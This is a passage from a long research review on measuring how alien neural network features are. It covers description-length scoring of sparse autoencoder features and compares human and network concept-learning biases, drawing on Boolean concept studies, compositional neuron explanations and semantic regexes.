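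Someone also has to decide which contexts an English phrase fits. The research group EleutherAI treats an explanation of a feature as a classifier. It should have high recall, meaning it catches most of the text that activates the feature, and high precision, meaning most of the text it catches activates the feature. Failures of recall and precision are the two kinds of exception in a two-part code, and they take different numbers of bits. Suppose the 30-bit rule in the worked example picks out 41 contexts, three of them wrongly, and misses two others. If the message lists each kind separately, as Quinlan and Rivest prefer, locating the three wrong inclusions among the 41 takes 4.5 bits each, and locating the two misses among the remaining 959 takes 9.4 bits each.

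Short phrases are often too vague to distinguish features. In a reanalysis of 722 human-labelled features from two language models, McCann (2026), *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that each label applied to about three features on average. If those features fire on different contexts, one phrase can't be exact for all of them, and the list of exceptions has to correct its errors. A phrase may also be vague and need a long list just because it was poorly written. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* similarly objects to scoring features through one-sentence explanations, because it is hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

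Natural language autoencoders don't need a human judge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes them as two copies of a language model, one that turns an internal state into English and another that turns the English back into an internal state. If the second state matches the first, the text has preserved the information. But a match shows only that another network can use the text. The two copies could end up with wording that works for them but would mislead a person, so the length of the text isn't a human description length.

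### Strong and weak activity

The score depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Suppose the rule for the Arabic feature described earlier is "Arabic script", and the feature fires on 1,000 tokens. With a threshold of zero, about 190 of them are not Arabic, and identifying those takes 697 bits. With a threshold of 5, about 20 are not Arabic, and identifying those takes 138 bits, about a fifth as many.

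A researcher who tries many thresholds and reports the one with the shortest description uses extra information. Quinlan and Rivest treat a threshold as part of the description and add the bits needed to specify it. Specifying one of 1,000 distinct strengths takes about 10 bits. Reporting the score at several thresholds is more informative.

Much of the existing work looks only at the highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, observe that an earlier method for describing neurons with logical formulas had this limit. They divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a later account of this work on image networks, finds that the quality of the explanations gives no reason to ignore the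 lower ranges. Some of the labels for the lower ranges are generic, such as "sky or blue", and most neurons share them. A short rule for a feature's weak activations may therefore describe something common to the whole network rather than something particular to that feature.

Selecting features for clarity creates another bias. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to label features, and its instructions for choosing good examples treat the strongest activation as the primary evidence and exclude any feature that mixes unrelated meanings. This filter makes sense for training a labeller, but a survey that used it would miss the best candidates, because a feature whose members seem unrelated to people could have a large alienness gap.

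### Compressing activity to choose a dictionary

Interpretability researchers already use description length for a different purpose. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use it to choose between sparse autoencoders, by counting the bits needed to transmit all of a layer's activity on each token. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the total is at most about

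L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, 65 of 25,000 features are active on a typical token. Naming them and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits in total. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits, though the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it loses some information. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits for the strength where its own formula adds them. With either figure, the moderately sparse dictionary gives the shortest message.

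The dictionary that gives the shortest message can also be the easiest to interpret. On images of handwritten digits, this dictionary contained pen strokes that several digits shared. Sparser dictionaries stored something close to whole digits, and denser ones stored small fragments.

Description length can also limit the number of overlapping features. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, and the dictionary could have one feature for each or add a third for "A and B". If A and B are independent, two features take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95, so the third makes the description longer. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, three features take only 0.69 bits. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the third feature in both cases.

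None of this measures how foreign a feature is. In this code, recording whether a feature is on takes about 242 bits per 1,000 contexts if it fires on 4% of them, whether those contexts are all in Arabic or a random selection. That is nearly the same as the 238-bit list in the worked example. The proposed score measures how much a rule can shorten that list. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers breaking a network into parts, not the later stage of labelling them. A researcher could use both methods by choosing a dictionary by compression and then scoring its features.

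Later work suggests that single directions may be the wrong unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of image networks, groups directions into blocks that switch on together. If 4,000 directions are grouped into 1,000 blocks of four, naming 10 active blocks takes 78 bits, while naming their 40 directions individually takes 319. The study found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. If language models are similar, a direction might have a long rule only because it is part of a block that has a simple rule.

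A short description could be of a network's activity, its parameters or its computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes these and argues that the aim is to understand the computations, and that descriptions of the other two are only stand-ins. The alienness gap also relies on a stand-in, because a firing set shows when a feature is active but not how the network computes it. A feature could have a short rule in a human grammar and still depend on a computation that nobody can follow.

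## Experiments on networks: do they find the same concepts easy?

Computing the alienness gap requires one grammar fitted to people and another fitted to the network. One way to find the network's grammar is to measure which concepts the network learns quickly, then look for a grammar in which those concepts have short descriptions. In 2022 Carcassi and Szymanik did this for small networks, using every concept that can be defined from four properties.

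### Every concept with four properties

Four yes-or-no properties define 16 possible objects. A concept is any set of these objects, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. Carcassi and Szymanik trained 25 networks on each concept, about 1.6 million in all. Each network had one input neuron per property, two layers of 16 neurons, and an output between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the object was a member. They trained each network for 400 passes through the objects.

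The measure of effort was the average loss over all of training. The loss on one object is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, so it is 0.69 for a pure guess and near zero for a confident correct answer. A network that learns a concept early has a low loss on most of the 400 passes.

Carcassi and Szymanik built their grammars from nine operators, which can form 512 sets. Of these, 468 can express every concept, and 358 differ from one another in the lengths they assign to concepts. For each of the 358, they calculated the rank correlation between length and effort, which compares only the order of the concepts. This suits a theory that doesn't predict how steeply effort should rise with length.

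The correlation was positive for every grammar but ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. It was much lower for grammars with a parity operator (XOR or "if and only if"). Parity functions have very short descriptions in these grammars, but networks are slow to learn them.

Neural networks have had trouble with parity since the perceptron, an early network whose output neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the weights for two properties are u and v and the threshold is t. To compute XOR, which is parity for two properties, the neuron must fire when either property is present alone, so u > t and v > t. It must stay off when both are absent, so t can't be negative. But then u + v is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both properties are present. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, and Carcassi and Szymanik made theirs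 large enough to represent all 65,536 concepts, but parity was still hard to learn.

Grammars with more operators also had higher correlations, which may be partly an artifact. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that the longest formula needed for any of these concepts has length 8 with all nine operators and 35 with only "or" and "not". With many operators, thousands of concepts therefore have the same length, and Carcassi and Szymanik suspect that these ties raise the correlation. They also used only one network design and one training procedure, so the exact figures may not carry over to other networks or procedures.

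### People and networks on XOR

People and networks appear to differ in whether they treat parity as a basic operation. The grammars that best predicted people's answers in the "wudsy" experiment include a parity operator, "if and only if", but the grammars that best fit the networks' effort do not. If this difference were real, a feature that computed parity would have a shorter description in the human grammar than in the network's, so its alienness gap would be negative.

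The evidence for the difference is weak. The grammar that best fit the human data did not fit reliably better than the one with only "and", "or" and "not". That ranking was also based on individual answers, while the networks' score reflects how hard each concept was overall. The closest human equivalent is average accuracy on each concept, which the grammar with only "and", "or" and "not" predicted better. On these comparable measures, a grammar without parity fits both people and networks slightly better.

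The two analyses also treat operators differently. Piantadosi and colleagues estimated from the data how many bits each operator adds, but Carcassi and Szymanik counted all operators equally. Nobody has tested the networks' effort against a grammar in which XOR adds a lot of length. Such a grammar might fit about as well as one without XOR. People also find parity hard, since the hardest Shepard type, type VI, is a parity rule.

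Carcassi and Szymanik conclude that if other evidence showed that people's language of thought has a parity operator, then data on how people learn would count against networks of this sort as models of people. So far, there is little evidence for such an operator.

### A preference that exists before training

The link between effort and length could come from how training adjusts a network, or the network could favour simple concepts from the start. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a strong preference for simple concepts before any training. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which concept it computed each time. Seven properties give 128 objects, so each concept is a string of 128 ones and zeros. They measured its complexity, K, with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated chunks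 as file compression does.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible concepts, nearly all of them complex. If the network had computed them all equally often, 100 million tries would almost certainly have produced no simple ones. Instead, the probability of a concept fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of concepts with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a concept of any given complexity. Goodman and colleagues' model of a human learner has a similar prior, in which longer rules are exponentially less probable.

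To find out whether the preference affects learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 objects and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ concepts fit the 64 training objects, so the training data alone could not determine the answers for the rest. The networks with the stronger preference usually learned a concept simpler than the true one, while the others usually learned a more complex one. The networks with the weaker preference made far more errors when the true concept was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

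This is good evidence that networks prefer simplicity, but "simple" here means compressible, which is not the same as having a short formula. The string for parity grows by adding the opposite of everything so far: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. A compressor can reuse the repeated blocks. Yet Carcassi and Szymanik cite earlier work in which simple networks very rarely computed parity. This doesn't contradict the result, because Mingard and colleagues use an upper bound on probability, which implies that complex concepts are rare but allows some simple ones to be rare too.

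The main experiments used small networks that received each property as a separate input. Mingard and colleagues say their result explains why large networks generalize at all. They expect much of the recent progress in language models to come from further inductive biases that training adds.

### The six Shepard types

No published study appears to have tested the language models of 2026 on all six Shepard types. In the closest work, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's Claude 2 to generate about 10,000 realistic classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on these problems so that it could learn similar ones from examples. They then froze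 its weights and tested it on the six types.

A second transformer was trained on artificial problems in which a weighted sum of the properties decided the answer. It did as poorly on type II as on type VI, and better on type IV than on type III. The perceptron argument explains this pattern. A weighted sum can define types I and IV but none of the others. In type III, for example, enlarging an object can add it to the concept or remove it, depending on its colour and shape, but a fixed weight for size must always count in the same direction. The "general" order that Pape and colleagues describe, in which type IV is second easiest and type II second hardest, is similar.

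The transformer that practised on realistic problems was closer to human adults in the standard experiments. It found type I easy and type VI hard, with types II to V close together in between. The mean squared difference between its error rates and people's was 0.03, against 0.26 for the other transformer. But it learned much faster than people and stopped improving after four blocks of 16 trials.

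Since the two transformers had the same design, the order of difficulty must depend partly on what a network has learned before. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to 15 experiments, including some on decision making, in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. The method predicted people's choices better than several established models. Claude 2 did not show the human pattern when the researchers prompted it with the six types, although another network came close to that pattern after practising on problems Claude 2 had written. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

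Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, took the opposite approach and trained a preference for short rules into the network. They used data from 96 adults who had learned types I to IV. A transformer trained only on these people's answers produced learning curves that barely correlated with the human ones (r = 0.022). Another transformer, which first learned to imitate Goodman and colleagues' rule learner on a million artificial problems and then trained on the human answers, reached a correlation of 0.938.

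The method worked on the "wudsy" data too. The transformer with both stages of training scored −69,424 on held-out answers, against −79,023 for the best grammar that Piantadosi and colleagues tested and −106,926 for a transformer without the first stage. This result doesn't show that networks need built-in rules to learn as people do, because answers from 96 people are very little data for a network with 30 million parameters. More data might have made the first stage unnecessary.

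After the second stage, which trained the transformer on human answers, its responses to the "wudsy" problems matched simpler rules than before, with 2.2 fewer operations on average. People therefore seem to favour simple rules more strongly than Lake and colleagues' grammar does. They had set the probabilities in that grammar mostly to equal values.

### Concepts learned from a prompt

Language models can also learn a concept from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning is closer to what a person does in a psychology experiment. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested it with an invented word, "bnik". An example might describe Alice as having 10 of 15 apples, followed by a "yes" or "no" for whether she has "bnik of the apples". After ten "yes" examples and ten "no"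 examples, the model had to answer for a new case.

The grammar for these concepts has operators for comparing numbers, multiplying the total by one of nine fractions, and joining conditions with "and" or "or". A concept's length is the number of operators it uses. "Fewer than 5" has one, "less than half" has two because it needs a multiplication, and "more than a fifth and less than half" has five. Wang and colleagues discarded any concept that was nearly the same as a shorter one. They then picked 18 concepts of each length from one to five and tested each model on 1,000 prompts per concept.

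| Model | Correlation of length with average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | −0.961 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | −0.898 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | −0.884 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | −0.854 | 0.065 |

Accuracy fell from 83% on the shortest concepts to 66% on the longest for the smallest Gemma model, and from 90% to 74% for the largest Qwen model. The correlations look stronger than they are because each is calculated from only five points, the averages for the five lengths, and averaging removes the differences between concepts of the same length.

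Accuracy could also drop for reasons other than a preference for simplicity. A learner has to find one boundary for "fewer than 5" but two for "more than 5 and fewer than 10". Twenty examples leave more doubt about two boundaries than about one, so even a learner with no preference between short and long rules would probably make more mistakes on the longer concept.

A better test uses examples that fit a simple and a complex explanation equally well. The 2025 paper *In-Context Occam's Razor* describes such a test on transformers that learned from sequences of symbols and from linear equations. A process in which each symbol depends on the previous two can reproduce any process in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, so data from the simpler process always fit both. The transformers still consistently favoured the simplest sufficient explanation. This is stronger evidence of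 a preference for simplicity, but it comes from sequences and equations rather than logical rules.

Wang (2025), in *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, a thesis that extends the "bnik" work, found a difference in difficulty that length doesn't explain. "More than half" and "less than half" are equally long in the grammar, but the language model K2-65b was generally more accurate on "more than" concepts at all five training checkpoints tested. People also take longer over "less than" and make more mistakes with it, and some linguists think it contains a hidden negation. Wang points out that a different grammar could make "less than" the longer concept, but the main experiments would then have to be rerun. With any grammar, if researchers change it whenever two concepts of equal length differ in difficulty, length will always seem to explain the results.

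Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) make the most direct comparison with people in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave language models the "wudsy" problems in words, describing each object with a phrase such as "medium blue rectangle". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects in each problem.

| Learner | Rules without quantifiers | Rules with quantifiers |
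|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 96.9% | 78.4% |

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. The stated rules agreed with 96.3% of its answers on the problems without quantifiers, so they were probably related to whatever produced those answers. But only 44.1% of its final rules were equivalent to the true rule, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian learner that used Piantadosi and colleagues' best grammar. For "circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4 gave a rule that amounted to "large green circles and medium yellow circles", which fits 71% of the examples. It also failed to state the other two XOR rules in their published sample, while the Bayesian learner expressed all three with "if and only if".

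High accuracy doesn't require the right rule, or a short one. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also add one case after another instead of looking for a short rule. That is possible for some concepts, but it is hard to reconcile as a general account with the finding that the best grammar fitted people's answers much worse without a preference for short rules. No one has a good record of the rules people use in this task, because participants' descriptions were too vague. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its successors may be able to state the XOR rules that it failed to state.

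In a further experiment, Loo and colleagues trained the Gemma model on people's answers. It then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new sequences of examples, against 57.6% for a copy trained on the correct answers. The fit was about as good for 20 rules left out of training. It didn't extend to rules about which colour is in the majority or minority, which use an idea that none of the training rules contained. A model can therefore learn to make human mistakes, but apparently only on rules that use ideas found in its training rules.

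### Is there one order of difficulty?

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that sufficiently general learners share an order of difficulty for concepts, and that human languages tend to have words for the easier ones. If all capable learners shared that order, nobody would need to fit separate grammars to people and networks.

Their main evidence concerns quantifiers. In a 2019 experiment, networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". The first two are monotone, meaning that adding members can change the answer in only one direction. Almost all simple quantifiers in human languages seem to have this property. A later study covered many more quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were easier to learn. The order of difficulty was similar for two different network designs. Ease of learning was a much better predictor of a quantifier's monotonicity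 than formula length was. Adults who learn invented quantifiers also find the monotone ones easier.

If the proposal is right, everyday concepts should be about as easy for networks as for people, and large alienness gaps should occur only for concepts that no language has a word for. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that the proposal can't hold for every possible concept, because no learner is best at everything. The Shepard types are a problem for it even among simple concepts. Their order of difficulty for people changes with the objects shown, and their order for a transformer changes with the problems it was trained on.

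They also argue that measuring ease of learning avoids the arbitrary choice of a language, but someone still has to choose the network's inputs. Suppose one input neuron encoded "even" instead of "red", as in the alternative vocabulary described earlier. Type VI would then depend on a single input, and the network would have to compute parity to pick out the blue things. The choice of inputs therefore affects which concepts are easy to learn, just as the choice of vocabulary in a grammar affects which concepts have short descriptions.

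Inferring a grammar from learning data is also difficult. Carcassi and Szymanik's 2023 simulations tested whether a known grammar could be recovered from such data. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that this succeeded in well under 1% of the simulated experiments, and only when the grammar had few operators, the learner strongly preferred simple rules and the experimental design was favourable. Measuring the alienness gap requires this kind of inference for both people and the network. But the gap depends only on description lengths, so a wrong grammar would do if it gave nearly the right lengths. Researchers would still need to check that its lengths hold for concepts outside the data they fitted.

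### From easy concepts to features

All these experiments measure how well a network sorts objects after seeing labels. A language model's features are by-products of learning to predict text, and nobody labels the concepts in advance. Two networks could learn the same concepts easily and still represent them with different features, just as GPT-4 matched people's accuracy but often stated the wrong rules.

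A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee familiar features either. A network that favours concepts with short descriptions in its own vocabulary will tend to learn them even when their descriptions in human terms are long, such as the feature for the first token of a split Arabic letter. The same preference could therefore produce both familiar features and features with a large alienness gap.

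Lake and colleagues looked inside their transformer after it had learned to answer the "wudsy" problems much as people do. Its internal states partly grouped by the kind of rule they matched. But the direction along which they varied most correlated with how likely the transformer was to answer "yes" (r = 0.986), and the next correlated with how uncertain that answer was (r = 0.877). Neither direction corresponds to a colour, a shape or a logical operator, the terms in which the human grammar describes the same behaviour.

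## Surveys of real features: what structured descriptions have measured

Researchers have written structured descriptions of thousands of real features and counted the parts of each description, but nobody has scored a language model's features in a grammar fitted to people. Researchers began with single neurons, which *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described with formulas built from "and", "or" and "not".

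### Logical formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas started with 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognizes scenes. They took each neuron's firing set to be the 0.5% of pixels on which it was most active. Their vocabulary was a set of 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours, which people had attached to the pixels of a large collection of photographs. They judged each formula by how well it matched the firing set:

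overlap = pixels in both ÷ pixels in at least one

If a neuron fires on 100 pixels and a formula picks out 100, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. To find a good formula, a program scored every label by itself and kept the ten best. It then extended each by one label, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a maximum length.

For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Three labels raised this to 0.12 and ten labels to 0.17. The ten-label formula covers tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, so "bullring" was too narrow a description. Across all the neurons, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little.

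An overlap of 0.1 leaves most of the firing set unexplained. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on 40 of 1,000 contexts, a rule that also picked out 40 contexts with this overlap would get only about seven of them right. Listing the firing set takes 238 bits, and correcting the rule's errors would take about 228. The rule would save 10 bits, but naming ten labels out of 1,105 takes about 100 bits. The comparison understates the match a little, because the layer represents each image as a coarse grid and a neuron's activity can extend past the edges of the right object. Even so, the length of the formula is a small part of a full description here.

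Mu and Andreas also looked by hand at 128 neurons and their ten-label formulas.

| What the neuron responds to | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One visual pattern, with related labels | 50 | towers |
| One visual pattern, with labels that seem unrelated | 28 | "cradle or autobus or fire escape" |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | "(water or river) and not blue" |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | |

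Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails. The formula that combines them looks bizarre because the vocabulary had no label for vertical rails. With that label, one literal would describe the neuron. More than a fifth of the sample was like this, so looking for strange formulas is an unreliable way to find alien features.

The same method worked less neatly on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using mainly parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words as the vocabulary. The overlap was still rising when formulas had more than 30 terms. Mu and Andreas print four neurons as examples and label only one "unclear", the one with the highest overlap, 0.586. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes a few words such as "nobody" from the second. Nearly every sentence has a noun, so the neuron probably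 fires on most inputs, and any formula true of most inputs would score well.

Better overlap between neurons and their descriptions correlated with better performance in the image network (r = 0.31) and worse performance in the sentence network (r = −0.60). Some of the easily described sentence neurons responded to shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping", which often appears in contradictions in the training data. So even when a short, human-readable rule describes a neuron accurately, the neuron may not be doing the task the way a person would.

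The search can miss the best formula because it drops a poor partial formula even if one more label would have made it excellent. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives an example of this and offers a method that is guaranteed to find the formula with the best overlap. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) varies the set of labels instead.

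### Semantic regexes

The most detailed survey of language-model features uses the semantic regexes mentioned earlier, which Boggust and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Ordinary regular expressions search text character by character, while semantic regexes can also search by meaning. They have three basic terms, called primitives (symbols, lexemes and fields), which can be modified or combined in several ways.

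| Component | Matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | a word in all its forms | *color* matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | words or phrases from an area of meaning | *color* matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | a pattern in one setting only | the field *color* in politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
| Sequence | one pattern directly after another | the lexeme *expect*, then the symbol "to" |
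| Alternation | either of two patterns | the symbol "and" or the symbol "or" |
| Optional part | a pattern that may be missing | "a", an optional colour, then a flower, matches "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

Boggust and colleagues applied the language to three dictionaries of sparse autoencoder features, one from GPT-2 Small and two from Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they showed GPT-4o mini the ten texts on which the feature was most active and asked for a short explanation followed by a semantic regex. For comparison, they had the same model describe the features in ordinary English using two existing methods: "token-act-pair", which shows it five texts with a number for the feature's activity on every token, and "max-acts", which shows it 20 texts with the active tokens marked.

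| Measure | Semantic regex | Max-acts | Token-act-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Identical descriptions from new samples of the same feature's texts | 33.6% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Detection score, smaller Gemma dictionary | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Purity score, smaller Gemma dictionary | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Semantic regexes are shorter in large part because they leave out padding. For one feature, the max-acts description was a long phrase about the number 54 and its use in years, times and references to events, while the semantic regex was the symbol "54".

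For the last two rows, GPT-4o mini read each description and judged which texts it fitted. Detection is the share it got right, averaged over texts that do and don't activate the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Purity is higher when the texts that seem to fit best do activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. That is generous, because although semantic regexes beat token-act-pair on several measures, max-acts is well ahead of them on purity in both Gemma dictionaries.

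To see whether people could use the descriptions, Boggust and colleagues gave them to 24 AI experts at Apple. For each description, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the feature's activity on the near miss from its highest activity on the other three. On 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the max-acts description.

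Two examples help explain the result. One feature fires on variants of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one participant wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the feature fired strongly. For a days-of-the-week feature, the regex led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated it because it responds more strongly to full sentences. The English description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases and worked better.

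Only about six people saw each description of each feature, so a few unusual participants could have changed the count. The researchers had chosen features for which both descriptions were accurate. This made the comparison of the two formats fair, but it excluded any feature that neither format could describe.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Surveys of this size depend on one language model to write the descriptions and another, or the same one, to check them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced several of the usual checks, including detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring. In fuzzing, the judge receives text with certain tokens marked and predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Intervention scoring changes the feature's activity and tests whether the effect on the model's output is interpretable.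 EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Checks that take little compute can be too easy to pass, because the texts that don't activate the feature are often a random sample and may include no near misses, as with the Arabic feature earlier. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They also write each explanation as a set of separate components and refine it step by step, and both the format and the refinement improved the explanations. Descriptions that have to exclude near misses will probably be longer, since "football" might have to become "football, but only the goalkeeper".

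*SAGE* (2025) addresses features that respond to several distinct patterns, which descriptions written in a single pass often miss. It has a language model propose several explanations, test them on the feature and revise them over many rounds.

Even an accurate description may fit many features. Of the 722 human-labelled features that McCann reanalysed, 101 have the label "plural nouns". These 101 come from two models and 18 layers, and the annotator noted that some are active in algebra, some in scientific text and some mainly after prepositions. Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about seven candidates. A judge who checks whether "plural nouns" predicts one of these features has no reason to notice that 100 others share the label.

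Boggust and colleagues count repeated descriptions as a benefit. Two Gemma features from different layers both got the symbol "Advertisement", and the researchers take this as a sign that the features are redundant. McCann would want to know whether some text activates one feature but not the other. If so, the shared description is too short for at least one of them.

High scores don't show that a network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with ones trained on copies of those models with random weights. Features from the random copies often scored about as well as features from the ordinary models, probably because many of them each fired on a single token, which is easy to describe.

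### Does the number of components measure alienness?

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features as symbols in an unknown and "alien" language. The semantic regex language was not designed to measure how alien a feature is, and counting the components in a regex for that purpose would often mislead.

Boggust and colleagues built the language by looking through thousands of features and adding a component for each recurring pattern it couldn't express. They stopped when it could describe every feature they had examined, so none of those features could turn out to be indescribable. This procedure also fits the language to what models respond to rather than to what people find easy to learn. For example, the feature for "54" takes one symbol, although hardly anyone sorts text by whether it contains a 54. In terms of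 the alienness gap, the symbol count mixes the human grammar with the network's.

Fields cause the most trouble because a field counts as one component even though its name can be any English phrase. Boggust and colleagues give "born", then a location, then a date as an example of a complex feature with three components. A single field called "statements of where and when someone was born" would reduce it to one. Almost anything with an English description, however long, could be reduced to one component in the same way. Including the length of each field's name in the measure, for instance by using the language-model code lengths discussed earlier, would prevent this.

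The count also isn't guaranteed to be the minimum, because several regexes can describe the same feature and GPT-4o mini writes only one of them. For example, it could write the symbol "German" with or without a context of Germany. Its description of a feature changed two-thirds of the time when it saw a different sample of texts. Averaging over a thousand features can reduce this noise, but the count for any single feature is unreliable.

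A stronger model can write a very different description. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text written from a feature's description activates that feature. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, descriptions by GPT-4o mini succeeded 21% of the time. GPT-5 reached 39%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40%, and a model that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 46%.

One of their features responds to the programming language Dart. GPT-4o mini had described it as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit that description didn't activate it at all. The trained model's description named Dart, its core library and a particular file, and the resulting text activated the feature more strongly than anything previously recorded for it. The correct description was also much longer, so a description can be short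 because the describer failed to identify what the feature responds to. Boggust and colleagues repeated part of their survey with the larger GPT-4o and got similar accuracy, but did not compare the number of components.

Some long descriptions contain only familiar concepts. One regex in the survey matches clothing or the name Ernest. Another matches "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and a series of other symbols, all in a context called "syntax". Boggust and colleagues regard such cases as tangled features that no description will make coherent. They could be right, but a feature would look the same if its members shared something that no English phrase captures.

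The count also leaves out exceptions. In a sample of 500 contexts where a feature fires and 500 where it doesn't, a description with the semantic regexes' average detection score of 0.79 would get 210 wrong, and listing those takes about 736 bits. With the max-acts score of 0.86, the list takes about 580 bits. The difference of 156 bits would probably outweigh what the shorter wording saves. These totals are too high because some of the errors come from the judge and not the description, but most of a feature's description length still seems to be in the exceptions, which nobody has counted.

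### Longer descriptions in later layers

The survey's main result about complexity, based on 1,000 features per layer in each of the three dictionaries, is that the average number of components rises from early layers to late ones. Descriptions with a single primitive become less common, and sequences and alternations become more common. Fields, the most abstract of the primitives, increasingly replace lexemes. Ma and colleagues have also used their component-based explanations to track complexity across layers.

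Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using models with random weights as a control. A feature that fires on one token scores 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. The average score rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones, so the rise comes from training and not just from stacking layers. The measure is crude, because a feature for the names of the months would score 3.6 bits even though a person can describe it in one word. A more direct comparison would use semantic regexes written for a random network's features, which no one has done.

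Complexity would rise if later layers combined the results of earlier ones, and the combinations could all be familiar. The pattern of "born", a place and a date has a longer description than "run", but it is no more alien to anyone who has read an encyclopedia. The number of components could also rise because GPT-4o mini is worse at summarizing later features and lists examples where a better describer would have found the rule.

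Another explanation applies only to the later layers. All these descriptions are about the text that activates a feature, but a late feature may be better described by the words it makes the model produce. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked out from the weights alone which tokens each feature promotes. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A feature like this might fire before "freezer" in a recipe and before "ice" in a report about a lake. A rule covering all those contexts would be much longer than "promotes words about cold".

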